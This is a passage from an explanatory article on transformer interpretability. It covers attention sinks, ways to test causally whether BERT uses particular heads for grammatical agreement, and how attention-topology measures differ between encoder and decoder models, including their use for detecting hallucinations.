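Newer work calls this behaviour an "attention sink", a token that attracts a large share of attention from many others. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require one. In the paper's task, a head must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. Softmax weights add up to 1, so the head cannot output zero by attending to nothing. It also cannot shrink every token's vector to zero, because those vectors are used to compute the average at the trigger. A single layer can therefore solve the task only by putting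 nearly all the weight on the first token whenever there is no trigger. Attention whose weights need not add up to 1 can solve the task without a sink.

But a head that attends to a sink is not always inactive. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in image models. The first kind have vectors less than a fifth of the normal length and contribute almost nothing. The second kind have vectors of ordinary length, and the head adds much the same vector to every token. The two kinds look alike in attention maps, but setting the sink's vector to zero hardly changed the model's final output for the first kind and changed it noticeably for the second.

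Kobayashi and colleagues' results suggest that attention to SEP in BERT usually passes on little information. However, they averaged over many heads of a frozen model, whereas Perez and Reinauer's best heads come from the late layers of a fine-tuned one. In the image models, the sinks that pass on information were concentrated in the deeper layers. Measuring the length of SEP's vector in Perez and Reinauer's best heads would show whether attention to SEP passes on information there.

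### What a causal test would look like

To find out whether BERT uses a head, researchers have to change the head and see what happens to its judgments. BLiMP is a good place to do this. A test of head [7; 0], frozen BERT's best single head for determiner-noun agreement ("Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs"), could have four steps:

1. Measure BERT's margin for each pair, which is the word-probability score of the acceptable sentence minus that of the unacceptable one.
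2. Replace the head's output with its average over many sentences, and measure the margin again.
3. Do the same on pairs that test other phenomena.
4. Repeat the experiment with other heads from the same layer.

These invented results would be good evidence that BERT uses head [7; 0] for agreement:

| Head replaced | Margin for agreement | Margin for island effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.5 |
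| [7; 0] | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Another head in layer 7 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

If the margin for island effects fell just as much, the head would matter to BERT in general but not to agreement in particular.

Patching is a more precise method. A researcher hides the noun in "Rachelle had bought that chair" and in a copy with "those" instead of "that", then runs BERT on the first sentence but replaces the head's output with its output from the second. If BERT's preference shifts from "chair" toward "chairs", the head carries information about whether the determiner is singular or plural.

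A negative result would be harder to interpret because many heads can handle determiner-noun agreement, so others could compensate for the loss of one. Researchers would also need to switch off groups of heads, such as the ensembles from the beam search.

The method used to switch off a head also affects the result. Kovaleva and colleagues made heads attend equally to every token, which adds information that a resting head's output normally excludes. Fesser and colleagues found this kind of effect in image models, where removing attention to a resting sink disrupted the output much more than setting the sink's vector to zero. Evening out a head's attention could therefore make BERT perform worse even if the head was contributing nothing.

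Even a positive result would show only that the head matters, not that its topology does. To test the topology, one could shuffle the rows and columns of the head's attention map in the same order. Every Betti number and every bar would stay the same, but each word would attend to the wrong words. If BERT's judgments got worse, that would suggest they depend on which words the head connects. The barcode could still be a useful sign of what the head does, but it would not describe the information that BERT uses.

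### From encoders to decoder models

BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R are encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. Most current language models are decoders, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

Muckatira and colleagues' models are small decoders with 35 to 130 million parameters. In the 60-million-parameter model, which has 64 attention heads, they measured how much the word that determines which sentence in a pair is acceptable attends to the earlier word it depends on. They compared an early stage of training with the point where accuracy on pairs with unfamiliar phrases reached 80%. The table shows the head whose attention increased most for each type of pair.

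| Type of pair | Example | Head | Increase in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | this sketch / sketches | [2; 7] | about 0.8 |
| Subject-verb agreement, verb differs | Paula references / reference | [6; 2] | 0.35 |
| Subject-verb agreement, noun differs | the students / student perform | [5; 0] | about 0.6 |
| Irregular past forms | the mushroom went / gone bad | [6; 2] | 0.35 |
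| "There" as subject | there is soon / willing to be | [5; 3] | 0.61 |

This measure identifies the words that a head connects, which a barcode does not. It shows that attention between the relevant words grows while the models learn the pattern. But Muckatira and colleagues did not switch off any heads, so the increases could accompany the learning without causing it. The table also lists the largest of 64 changes in each case, and some large increases would occur by chance.

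The topological features would behave differently in a decoder. Only one of the two attention weights between a pair of tokens can be above zero, so merging them loses no information about direction. The circular patterns that AlMarri's method misses cannot occur in a decoder, because they require attention in both directions.

Position also affects the bars more in a decoder than in an encoder. A decoder's second token divides its attention between two tokens and its tenth among ten, so early tokens tend to have stronger links. If each token in a ten-token text divides its attention evenly among the tokens it can attend to, and each link takes the larger of the two weights between its tokens, H0M is 0.90 in an encoder but 0.79 in a decoder.

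In a decoder, the attention rows for the two sentences in a minimal pair can differ only from the first changed word onward. In "These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla", the decoder processes "These casseroles" before it reaches the verb, so the rows for those two words are identical in both sentences. In BERT, the wrong verb can affect every row.

Resting heads pose another difficulty, because the same resting state can give a very low or a very high H0M, depending on the model. In many decoders, resting heads attend to the first token, which produces a star with strong links and a low H0M. Some newer models add a separate sink parameter that takes up attention without being a token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) gives DeepSeek-V4 as an example, though the first token in that model can still receive a lot of attention. If the parameter absorbs nearly all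 of a head's attention, the links between tokens become very weak and H0M approaches 1.

Researchers would therefore need to retest a rule such as "choose the sentence with the lower H0M" in each kind of decoder and search again for suitable heads. They already use attention topology on decoders to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported statements. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) tracked how loops in the attention graphs change from layer to layer in three Llama-type models. Its best method ranked a hallucinated text above a factual one 82% to 83% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for a simpler attention score.
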